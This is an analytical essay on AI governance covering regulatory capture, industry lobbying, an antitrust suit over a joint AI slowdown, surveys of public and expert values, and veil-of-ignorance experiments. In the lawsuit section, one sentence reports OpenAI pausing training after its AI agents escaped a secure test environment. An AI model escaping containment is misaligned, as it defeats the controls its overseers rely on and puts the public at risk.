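Bacchi also expects analysts to question their own proposals in the same way. If the union wants a tax on automation instead, it treats the division of the savings as the problem and may overlook customers who would pay the tax through higher prices. Her questions are good for exposing unstated assumptions, but they can't show that anyone designed the programme to protect the company, and Bacchi says deliberate manipulation is not her focus.

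Allan McConnell's *Hidden Agendas* (2017) examines deliberate concealment by asking who is hiding what, from whom, by what means and with what results. A journalist might suspect that the AI company paid for the courses to prevent a tax on automation. She might answer that the company's lobbyists hid their campaign against the tax from the public, though not from the minister, by arguing their case in private and describing the $25 million as charity. While the campaign stays secret, the tax never reaches parliament. If the campaign becomes public, the minister may have to reconsider the tax, or voters may not care.

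Once the journalist has written down her suspicion in this form, she can test it by asking for records of the meetings and finding out when the company first offered the money. If it did so a year before anyone proposed the tax, she is probably wrong. McConnell offers four criteria for judging whether a hidden agenda is plausible, a lower standard than proof. He also allows that hidden agendas may sometimes help governments govern. For instance, officials might conceal a flaw in a public computer system until engineers fix it.

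McConnell, Grealy and Lea (2020), in *Policy success for whom?*, ask how far a policy succeeded for each person or group with a stake in it. They tried the method on an Australian programme that repaired houses to improve Indigenous people's health. van Uffelen, Goyal and Martinez-Reyes (2025), in *(Not) just policy success*, explain the three main kinds of success. A programme succeeds if it achieves its aims, a process succeeds if people accept how the government made the policy, and a policy succeeds politically if it helps the politicians behind it.

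If only 1,000 of the 5,000 clerks find comparable work, the programme has failed most of them. It may still be a political success for the minister, who can say she acted. If it also prevented a tax that would have cost the AI company $200 million a year, the company's $25 million was well spent. The analyst has to make the opposite case for each party. For example, parliament might have rejected the tax anyway, in which case the company gained only goodwill. The parties may also disagree about what to measure. *Whose Success Counts* (2026) asks whether politicians, administrators and beneficiaries mean the same thing when they call a policy successful.

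Heymans and Heyman go too far when they suggest that analysts can infer people's intentions from who succeeded. The colleges that teach the clerks would earn millions from the programme even if they had never asked for it.

### The missing red lines

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger belonged to the 52-member expert group that drafted the European Commission's 2019 AI ethics guidelines. His newspaper article *Ethics Washing Made in Europe* (2019) is a rare insider account of how such a text changed. He wrote that only four members of the group were ethicists and that industry was especially well represented.

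Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning specialist at the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to draft "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons and government scoring of citizens. Metzinger says the group's chairman, a former Nokia executive, asked him to remove the phrase "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and other members who wanted a "positive vision" then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" too. The published guidelines discuss citizen scoring and autonomous weapons as "critical concerns".

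Bacchi's first question helps explain why the wording mattered. Calling a scoring system a red line implies that the problem is its existence, whereas calling it a concern implies that the problem is careless use, so a company can go on selling it.

Metzinger's account is good evidence about the edits, because readers can check the final wording. It is weaker evidence about motives, because he had lost the argument and some of his opponents may have sincerely believed that an advisory group should not announce bans. Bergmann's role also doesn't fit a simple division between industry and ethics, since he worked for a company and helped write the red lines. Metzinger himself called the process ethics washing but still considered the guidelines the best in the world at the time. The opponents' victory only partly lasted, because the EU's AI Act later banned social scoring, although it doesn't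 cover military weapons.

### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture is the steering of public rules towards the interests of the industry they regulate. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, under which a policy must both harm the public interest and result from the industry's influence on policymakers. A good rule that a company persuades officials to adopt therefore isn't capture, and neither is a bad rule that officials come up with without industry influence.

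Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with policy experts from government, universities and civil society. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. In 15 of the interviews, experts said that companies influence which issues policymakers discuss, and in 13 they mentioned direct advocacy. Ten interviews covered influence through academics, and nine covered control over the information that reaches officials. The companies' prestige and their influence on the media each came up in seven. These counts do not measure how well each form of influence works.

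In the economist George Stigler's 1971 theory of regulatory capture, established companies ask for strict rules, such as licences, to keep out competitors. Most of the experts were more worried about weak rules, or none. One described attempts to widen the AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing-power threshold at which a model counts as advanced.

Most of them did not think the industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were concerned about its influence. Two years later, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed and describe that influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

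People can also disagree about capture because they have different values. When Wei and colleagues asked what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 goals, including preventing harm, innovation, privacy and national competitiveness. If companies persuade a government to drop compulsory safety tests, someone who mainly wants to prevent harm would call that capture, while someone who mainly wants innovation might call it good advice. Anyone who alleges capture therefore relies on a normative framework, and should say which one. The accuser may have an interest too, and Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of capture.

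### Evidence in public comments

Most AI lobbying happens in private, but US federal agencies normally publish the comments they receive on proposed rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information to find out whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, as some theories of regulatory capture predict.

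Tran and colleagues found that, at equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which usually represent the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did. The researchers suspect that companies make informal arguments themselves and leave the legal ones to their associations.

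Businesses wrote 709 of the comments that Tran and colleagues analyzed, more than any other group. But the researchers excluded 10,452 short submissions, 8,327 of them from individuals. The businesses' lead therefore shows who sends regulators long documents, but it is weak evidence of how many people object to a rule.

Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between businesses and other commenters in how often they cited their own organisation's work. Thirty-eight commenters, ten of them businesses, accounted for 55% of these self-citations. In their discussion, Tran and colleagues write that businesses most often refer to their own research. This conflicts with their figures for research articles, which show that universities cited their own work 40% of the time and businesses 16%.

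The study is good evidence against one mechanism of capture, but it can't rule out others, since a company whose lobbyists meet officials in person has less need for citations. Tran and colleagues also cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule may match one group's wishes without that group having captured officials, who may simply have agreed with the group.

### Money for research, lobbying and elections

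Companies also fund many of the academics who advise governments. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared this funding to the tobacco industry's funding of health research. They looked at computer science professors at four leading universities in the United States and Canada, and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

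The figure shows how common the ties are, but not whether they change anyone's conclusions. Medicine has better evidence on this. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, compared studies of drugs and medical devices and found that those with industry sponsors were about 27% more likely to report favourable results. A similar study of AI ethics could compare how often papers with and without company funding recommend binding laws rather than voluntary codes.

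A funder can also influence a field by choosing which research to support, even if it never changes a result. Suppose 50 researchers want to make facial recognition more accurate across ethnic groups and 50 want to study whether cities should use it at all. If a company funds 30 of the first group and five of the second, every paper may be honest, but a minister who reads them all will see about six times as much research on accuracy as on whether to use the technology.

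Employers have more direct power. In December 2020, Timnit Gebru left Google after a dispute over a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. *Decolonial AI* severely criticises AI companies, yet two of the three researchers who wrote it worked at Google's DeepMind. Working in industry doesn't determine what people write, though it may affect what they can publish.

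A company's lobbying is somewhat better evidence of what it wants than its published principles are, because lobbying costs more. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. In federal filings for 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. The filings don't divide these totals by subject, so Meta's also covers matters such as privacy and child safety.

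Campaign spending shows that AI companies and their executives don't all want the same rules. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes state AI laws and wants a single national framework, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety law for advanced AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

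Anthropic's donation is consistent with a sincere concern about safety, but also with a plan to win rules that Anthropic already follows and its competitors would find expensive. The amount doesn't show which explanation is right.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that will make subscriptions less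 valuable.

The subscribers object to rivals choosing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to government regulation or to companies asking for an exemption from competition law, and *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) adds that they would also accept each company deciding by itself to slow down. As evidence of earlier coordination, they cite a July 2026 statement in which senior staff at several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

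That sentence fits a concern for either safety or profit. Suppose a company that paused alone for a year would lose $3 billion in sales to its rivals, but if all four paused, none would lose customers and each would save $2 billion in training costs. A company that feared a catastrophe would want the joint pause because pausing alone would be expensive and leave the other three racing, while a company that cared only about money would want it for the $2 billion.

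People who think leading AI companies support regulation out of self-interest can point out that a joint slowdown would protect those companies' position and give them a large role in writing the rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who know little about a new technology turn for advice to dominant companies, which have a stake in the outcome. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is also sceptical of central regulation, but it observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. This is only modest evidence against the self-interest explanation, because few of those companies had rivals as expensive to keep up with as today's AI companies do.

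Amodei's conduct is also ambiguous. He asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". People planning a secret cartel seldom ask for permission in public, but they would benefit from legal protection for talks between competitors. Altman replied that the companies need not wait for an exemption. On 26 September Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time after its AI agents escaped from a secure test environment. A company loses more by pausing alone than by pausing jointly, so this slightly supports the view that safety is the motive, though OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid being sued.

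Better evidence would come from cases where safety and profit lead to different behaviour.

| What to look at | More likely if safety is the main motive | More likely if profit is the main motive |
|---|---|---|
| What slows down | Training of the most capable models | Price cuts and product improvements |
| Whom the limits affect most | The leading companies | Newcomers and makers of open-weight models |
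| Who checks compliance | Outside inspectors | The companies themselves |
| Where the savings go | Safety research | Shareholders |
| What lobbyists ask for in private | The limits the company supports in public | Weaker limits, or exemptions |
| What a company does if it falls behind | It keeps supporting the slowdown | It withdraws its support |

If the case goes ahead, the subscribers' lawyers could demand internal emails, which might help with the last three rows. They might also find that executives both feared a catastrophe and welcomed the savings. It would then help to know whether the executives would have supported the slowdown if it had cost them $2 billion instead of saving them that much.

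The court may not need to decide on motives. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society said the ban protected public safety, but the justices rejected that defence. The AI companies could therefore lose even if they were sincere, or win despite selfish motives if the judge found that four public statements did not amount to an agreement.

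In their claim, the subscribers count paying customers, measure benefit by the value of a subscription, and use full competition as the baseline. Someone who also counted everyone an AI accident might kill could reach the opposite conclusion about the slowdown. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also makes a safety argument, warning that AI "could kill us all" if companies control safety through private agreements. Lawyers in such cases usually take their fees from any settlement, so he has a financial interest too. President Trump, who rejected the executives' calls for regulation, described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Anyone who repeats that charge should be able to answer McConnell's questions about who is hiding what from whom.

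### Why a motive does not refute a claim

People commit the genetic fallacy when they reject a claim just because of where it came from. If AI companies would profit from a slowdown, it doesn't follow that developing AI at full speed is safe, and Rowley's fee doesn't show that the companies acted legally.

The source of a claim matters when readers have to take someone's word for it. Suppose two laboratories test the same 200 AI models, half of them safe and half dangerous. The first is independent and passes 90 of the safe models and 20 of the dangerous ones, so 90 of its 110 passes, or 82%, are correct. The second depends on the developers for its income and passes 98 of the safe models and 80 of the dangerous ones, so only 55% of its passes are correct.

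A pass from the dependent laboratory is therefore almost worthless, because a reader who knew nothing about a model would already have put its chance of being safe at 50%. But a pass is not evidence that the model is dangerous. Readers should take a fail from this laboratory seriously, because it is right about 20 of the 22 models it fails (91%), slightly better than the independent laboratory's 80 out of 90 (89%).

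Who makes an argument matters much less when readers can check it for themselves. If a company publishes its data and calculations, a critic can repeat the work and find any mistakes. A conflict of interest deserves closer attention when the data are secret, when the analyst could have chosen a different baseline or measure of benefit, or when the people who would lose from a policy had no chance to reply. In those cases, a reader could ask for unpublished results or look for a study by someone with the opposite interest.

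The same precautions apply to the industry's critics. Campaign groups need donations, and academics need grants. Researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI find it easier to raise money when people fear AI, so their estimates need checking too.

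## What surveys and experiments show about the values people choose

The people in organisations that publish AI principles and lobby over rules are a small part of the population. To find out what other people want, researchers have asked them which values matter most, or run experiments in which they choose rules for an AI system.

### How practitioners and the public rank values

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, surveyed three groups in the United States: a census-representative sample of 743 people, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data), and 175 people who work on AI. They recruited most of the AI practitioners through Twitter and the rest through mailing lists at one large technology company. After removing inattentive respondents, they analysed answers from 516,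 607 and 140 people, respectively.

Respondents first picked the five most important of twelve values. In the census-matched group, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked performance, privacy and accountability. The crowdworkers' choices were similar. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often, and fairness, dignity, inclusiveness and solidarity more often.

The respondents then rated single values for a particular system, such as bank software that predicts who will repay a loan. One question was "How important is it that the system is fair?" Practitioners rated most values, including fairness, lower than the public did. But they had ranked fairness higher than the public did when they had to choose among values, so a company could truthfully cite either result.

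Jakesch and colleagues also asked what developers should do when treating everyone equally would make a system's predictions less accurate. The census-matched group split almost evenly between fairness and performance. Across all three groups, respondents tended to choose performance for medical diagnosis and film recommendations, and fairness for bank loans and advertising. The same person may want the most accurate diagnosis as a patient and equal treatment as a loan applicant, so a single ranking of values for all AI systems would misrepresent many people's views.

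Among practitioners, 52% described themselves as liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and Jakesch and colleagues calculated that this explained about 27% of the difference in how the two groups valued fairness. People who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness before performance. The type of system, the group, and respondents' backgrounds and politics together explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in ratings, and most of the disagreement was between people in the same group.

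### Where experts and the public differ most

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center study, compared the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 experts who had written for or spoken at AI conferences, using surveys from August to October 2024. Pew recruits the public through random samples of home addresses, which makes its figures for the public more reliable than those from volunteers. The expert figures describe only the experts who replied.

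| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will improve how people do their jobs over 20 years | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Extremely or very concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
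| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in my life | 57% | 55% |
| More worried that government will regulate too little than too much | 56% | About 60% |

Experts and the public differed most on whether AI would benefit them personally, with experts three times as likely to expect that it would. Experts may be more optimistic because they know more, or because they are well placed to profit. Knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because experts also disagreed with one another. Among them, 63% of men expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of women. Six in ten experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those who worked at companies. This doesn't prove that employers change people's minds, because people who distrust companies may choose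 university jobs.

Most of the questions asked for forecasts, and the public may be mistaken about these. For example, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, but only 33% of the public did. There is less reason to defer to experts on how bad it would be if people had less contact with one another. The agreement on regulation is also limited, because someone worried about her job and someone worried about extinction could give the same answer but want different laws.

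*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a newer survey of practitioners and the public that focuses on language technologies, notes that everyone in both of Pew's samples lived in the United States. Another Pew survey, *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned or more excited. In the median country, 34% were more concerned. The figure was about half in the United States and Italy, and 16% in South Korea. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones.

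An American campaigner who says "people" fear AI is generalising from one of the most worried countries. But online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach younger, better educated and more urban people, which may explain some of the enthusiasm for AI there. Measuring trust in AI also doesn't show how people rank their values. A farmer may welcome AI because her village has no doctor, and still object to a foreign company owning her medical data.

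### Researchers in poorer countries

Interviews can bring out such distinctions. In *A Qualitative Study on Cultural Hegemony and the Impacts of AI*, Brown, Larasati and colleagues (2024) found 27 in-depth studies of how AI researchers and developers see the technology's effects. Eleven covered North America, Europe, Australia or Taiwan, two covered the Asia-Pacific region, two had participants from several regions, and twelve did not discuss who the participants were. A further search for underrepresented countries produced only four more works. They searched only in English, and they add that researchers from poorer countries often move to richer ones for higher salaries.

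In the studies from rich countries, practitioners often focused on the quality of their tools and obeying the law. In interviews, 21 practitioners in Australia showed more concern with legal compliance than with wider ethical effects. In another study, 33 practitioners at three technology companies described how they tested software for fairness. The companies often put customers ahead of the groups their systems might disadvantage.

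Researchers in poorer countries more often raised the influence of foreign corporations, rich governments and private foundations. In 16 interviews in Cambodia and Senegal, participants named foreign consultants and governments among the main actors in their countries' AI development. Participants in Senegal added that private companies often held the data that local researchers needed. Testing for biased predictions would not address the complaint about foreign influence, because a foreign owner can still control software that is equally accurate for everyone.

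These interviews support the decolonial critics' claim that the usual lists of AI principles leave out concerns about power. There are too few studies to show how common these concerns are, and an AI researcher in Dakar doesn't necessarily share the priorities of a data labeller there. Views of foreign partnerships also vary. Brown and colleagues cite an analysis of statements by the founders of an African AI master's programme that Google and Facebook supported. The founders wanted to build local expertise and direct research towards African problems, and the analysis found that even individual founders had mixed views about relying on Western partners.

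### Welfare claimants and everyone else

The people who bear a system's errors can be a minority within a rich country too. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, asked people about AI programs that would decide benefit claims faster than public servants but wrongly reject more applicants. In the first of three studies, 987 Americans, a fifth of them welfare claimants, rated 36 combinations of speed and error on a scale from 0 ("definitely a public servant") to 100 ("definitely the AI program"). The program cut the usual eight-week wait by one to six weeks and made 5% to 30% more wrongful rejections.

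On average, people would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. Claimants' scores were 5.9 points lower than other people's, and 5.7 points lower in a second study, of 1,462 people in Britain. The gap is modest, but an average can hide it. For example, if non-claimants gave a program 52 and claimants gave it 46, on a scale where 50 is neutral, a population with one claimant in five would average 50.8. A minister could report that the public slightly preferred the program, even though claimants, whose cases it would decide, leaned against it.

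Dong and colleagues asked some claimants and non-claimants to answer as they thought the other group would. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the first study. In the British study, their guesses were still 4.2 points too high, despite a small payment for each close guess. British claimants predicted non-claimants' answers almost exactly. The researchers found no credible evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they knew claimants or had once claimed other benefits themselves. Officials who try to imagine what claimants want could easily make the same mistake, when they could ask them at little cost.

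In the third study, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs. Both groups gave similar weight to wrongful rejections, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did. This weakens a common argument for these systems, that people in hardship need quick decisions above all. In the British study, reminding people that a rejected applicant could appeal did not significantly change their preferences, so a right of appeal may reassure claimants less than its supporters expect.

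The first two studies took place in February and September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, according to an earlier version of the paper, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024). Claimants who have since used chatbots may have become more or less willing to let AI decide.

### Values that nearly everyone endorses

Opinions about a new technology can change quickly, so John P. Nelson argues in *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that policymakers should start from people's more stable commitments. He uses the policy scholar Barry Bozeman's idea of public values, meaning a society's near-consensus on people's rights and obligations and the principles of government. In Bozeman's survey of more than 2,000 US citizens, over 90% supported free speech, religious freedom, equal civil rights, equality between men and women, physical liberty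 and safety from harm. Over 80% supported protecting minority interests, access to health care, economic opportunity and privacy.

Nelson criticises AI principles for being too abstract, but public values have much the same weakness. If over 90% of people support free speech and over 80% support privacy, more than 70% must support both. When a journalist uses AI to identify protesters from photographs, the two values conflict for most people, and the survey provides no way to rank them. Nelson accepts that people disagree about what these values mean in particular cases, and wants citizens to work out the details through discussion.

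The survey is more useful for ruling policies out. For example, an official who proposed an AI system that openly gave women fewer civil rights could not claim that Americans were divided about the principle. The survey describes only US citizens, so it would be a poor guide to how American companies should treat workers or users abroad.

### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant

People who answer surveys know their own position in life, and many may choose what suits them. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested what people choose when they don't know their position, as in Rawls's thought experiment. They ran five online studies with 2,508 people in total and analysed the responses of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

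Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees for money. Chance put every player in one of four fields, some thick with trees and some nearly bare. An AI assistant would help the group, and the participant chose its rule:

- Under the maximising rule, the assistant would "Collect as many trees as possible", which meant helping players in the richest fields.
- Under the rule for helping the worst off, it would collect trees for the players who were most disadvantaged at the start.

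Participants in the control condition learned their field before choosing, while those in the veil condition learned it afterwards. The other three players were computer programs, though in most of the studies the researchers told participants that these players were human.

| Study | People recruited | What was new | Effect of the veil on choosing to help the worst off | Effect on keeping a choice that no longer paid |
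|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version, with written descriptions | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger sample | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 891 | A game played in real time | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 | Not significant |
| 5 | 235 | Rules called only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | Not significant | Not significant |

The effects are odds ratios. A ratio of 2.6 means that if half of the people who knew their field chose to help the worst off, about 72% of those who didn't know would do so. The first study's ratio of 9.3 is probably too high, because its sample was small and the two large studies found much weaker effects.

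The last column shows what people chose once they knew their positions. After the game, the researchers assigned each participant a new field and asked which rule she would choose in another round. They focused mainly on people who had gained from their first choice but would lose by repeating it. In the second study, 66% of those in this group who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst off kept that rule, compared with 30% in the control condition. Among those who had first chosen the maximising rule and then moved to a poor field, only 29% in the veil condition and 33% in the control condition kept it. The extra round was hypothetical, so participants lost no money by keeping a principle.

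All four fields were equally likely, so someone who only wanted the highest average payment should have chosen the maximising rule behind the veil. Harsanyi expected people in nearly this situation to maximise the average, yet most participants chose to help the worst off. Attitudes to risk, which would include caution about ending up in a bare field, explained about 7% of the variation in choices in Weidinger and colleagues' first study, while mentions of fairness in participants' own explanations accounted for 51%. The 51% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who has just chosen to help "the most disadvantaged" will naturally say that she did so to be fair, whatever her motive was at the time.

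In the fifth study, participants saw charts of who would get what, but no description of the rules, and the veil had no significant effect on their choices. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that people may need a verbal description to reason morally about a rule. Alternatively, the study may have been too small to detect an effect, since only 196 people remained in the analysis. In DeepMind's summary for general readers, *How can we build human values into AI?*, Gabriel and McKee (2023) wrote that the preference for helping the worst off appeared in all five versions, without mentioning this exception.

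### Other experiments with the veil

Weidinger and colleagues offered only two rules. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had earlier offered four, in an experiment that *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes before repeating it with AI agents in place of people. Groups of five students, 34 groups in all, had to agree unanimously on one of these principles for distributing income:

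- Make the lowest income as high as possible.
- Make the average as high as possible.
- Make the average as high as possible, but guarantee everyone a minimum.
- Make the average as high as possible, but limit the gap between rich and poor.

In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, most groups chose a guaranteed minimum, and almost none chose Rawls's principle of absolute priority for the worst off. Participants in the tree game may therefore have wanted some protection for the worst off rather than absolute priority for them, but they had only two rules to choose from, so their choices can't show which they wanted.

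The veil can also lead people to favor the largest total benefit. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) found that people who had first reasoned behind a veil made more utilitarian choices about a medical dilemma, a charitable donation and the policy for driverless cars. This is compatible with the tree game result. Suppose a car must either kill nine pedestrians or hit a wall and kill its one passenger. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the ten people is more likely to survive if the car spares the pedestrians. In the tree game, not knowing which field she will get draws a player's attention to the worst one.

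The most direct evidence that the veil of ignorance reduces self-interest comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, asked people whether a scarce ventilator should go to a younger or an older patient. Older participants normally opposed favouring the young, but supported it when they imagined not knowing their own age. The first study had 414 participants, and a repeat with 1,276 confirmed the result.

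### From what people prefer to what is right

Survey answers depend heavily on the options offered. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked millions of people around the world whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Many chose the young over the old, but they had no option to ignore age. In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added an option to treat everyone equally, and most people chose it. A manufacturer that programmed its cars from the first survey would have followed a preference that many respondents didn't hold.

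A well-designed survey can still find that most people hold an unjust view. In 1958 only 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people. Jakesch and colleagues note that their respondents' preference for safety over autonomy doesn't show that developers ought to share that preference. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that public systems should follow the wishes of the people they serve.

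Weidinger and colleagues rely on a different premise, that choices people make impartially and still endorse afterwards have more moral authority than others. This is plausible, but it's a moral claim that their experiment can't test. The experiment also leaves out some considerations that critics of redistribution think important. Players got their fields by chance, so none had earned a good one, and nobody owned the assistant. Weidinger and colleagues suggest studying ownership next. If one player had built the assistant, even a participant behind the veil might have thought that player deserved more of its help.

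Surveys can settle factual claims in moral arguments, such as that the public wants faster decisions or that everyone agrees about fairness. They can also show who has to give reasons. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that guidelines could require AI developers to justify any choice that goes against widely held preferences. Suppose a benefits office wants a program that saves three weeks but wrongly rejects 5% more applicants, and most claimants object. The office might reply that it will pay everyone until their appeals are over, or that people are going hungry while they wait. Claimants could check both replies. The office could not justify the program just by saying that most taxpayers like it, because taxpayers don't bear its errors.

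It is sometimes easy to defend a framework that people reject. Most owners of polluting factories would reject a limit on emissions, but their neighbours' health is enough to justify one. In other cases, the defence depends on whose interests the framework counts. If most people oppose delaying AI, a longtermist can reply that nearly everyone whose interests she counts has not been born yet and cannot be surveyed. She would still have to explain to people alive today why they should bear the burden of the delay.

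## Who should choose the framework

A benefits office can learn from a survey that most claimants oppose its new AI program, but someone still has to decide whether that opposition should stop the program. Elected governments, international bodies, experts and AI companies all claim some right to make such decisions, and many democratic theorists would include everyone AI affects. Who decides matters because each group has reasons to favour different people.

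| Who decides | Best argument for | Main objection | Who is likely to come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected governments | Voters can remove them, and courts can enforce their laws | They don't answer to foreigners or future people | Present voters |
| International bodies | They can make rules for a technology that crosses borders | Some members rule people who never elected them | States with bargaining power |
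| Experts | They understand risks that most ministers don't | Knowing the size of a risk doesn't tell anyone how much risk to accept | People whose problems the experts study |
| Companies | They know their systems and can change them quickly | Nobody authorised them, and they profit from the result | Shareholders and paying customers |
| Everyone affected | The people who bear the consequences help to decide | No existing institution can bring them together | Majorities, and people with time to take part |

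Most real arrangements involve several decision-makers. A parliament might set the highest acceptable risk, appoint experts to test whether a model exceeds it, and let the company choose how to comply. Parliament would still have made the main choice of values, although experts and engineers did most of the work.

Companies that promise to "democratise" AI often mean only that more people will be able to use it. In *Democratising AI* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues distinguish this from letting more people help develop AI, share in its profits, or share control over decisions about it. They give priority to shared control, because people who have it may decide to limit access. For example, voters who feared biological weapons could ban open-weight models, even though releasing the models would let more people use them.

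### Affected by a decision, or subject to it

Democratic theorists have two main rules for deciding who should have a say in a decision. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests the decision affects, and the all-subjected principle includes everyone who has to obey it.

Suppose an American company releases a model that a billion people use. The company closes the accounts of users who break its rules, and Congress requires a licence for the next version.

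| Person | Does the model affect her? | Must she follow the company's rules? | Must she follow the licensing law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer at the company in California | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A shopkeeper in Lagos who uses the model | Yes | Yes, while she uses it | No |
| A translator in Manila who loses work to the model but never uses it | Yes | No | No |
| A villager in Peru who could die if the model helped someone make a biological weapon | Yes, through the risk | No | No |

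The all-affected principle would give all four women a say in both the company's rules and the law. The all-subjected principle would give the shopkeeper a say in the rules but not the law, and the translator and the villager no say in either.

In *Who Should Decide?* (2024), the political philosopher Laura Valentini distinguishes two meanings of "subjected". A person can be forced to act by the threat of sanctions, or she can be issued authoritative commands. The shopkeeper receives the company's commands whatever her alternatives, but how much force is behind them depends on those alternatives. Losing her account is a minor threat if a rival offers a similar model, and a serious one if her business can't run without the company's.

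Governments can't justify the present electorate just by choosing the narrower principle. Robert Goodin argues in the opening chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024) that both principles would give votes to many foreigners. States claim the right to prosecute people anywhere for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism, so people everywhere are subject to those laws. In AI policy, American export controls also bind Dutch and Taiwanese companies that use American technology to make chips or chipmaking machines.

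If everyone in the world had an equal vote on the licensing law, Americans would have about 4% of the votes. Goodin suspects that people resist such proposals to protect their privileges, as middle-class British voters did in the nineteenth century after they won the vote themselves. He also considers a milder reform, in which foreigners vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them.

Valentini doubts that either principle works in general. In an example she borrows from the philosopher Robert Nozick, a woman's choice of husband deeply affects the suitors she rejects, but they have no right to vote on it. A university's choice of lecturer likewise affects every candidate, but letting them all take part in the decision would be absurd. She sees democracy as a set of institutions that people can justify by values such as equality, security and respect for rights, so who should decide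 depends on which arrangement serves those values best in the case at hand.

She finds the all-affected principle more plausible as a guide to whose interests decision-makers should consider, though even then it has exceptions. This version demands much less of decision-makers than the one Macdonald defends in *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy*, in which the principle distributes political power. Under the weaker version, the AI company could consider the translator's interests by paying for a study of job losses, and then release the model anyway. If she and others like her had a share of the power, they could delay the release or demand compensation.

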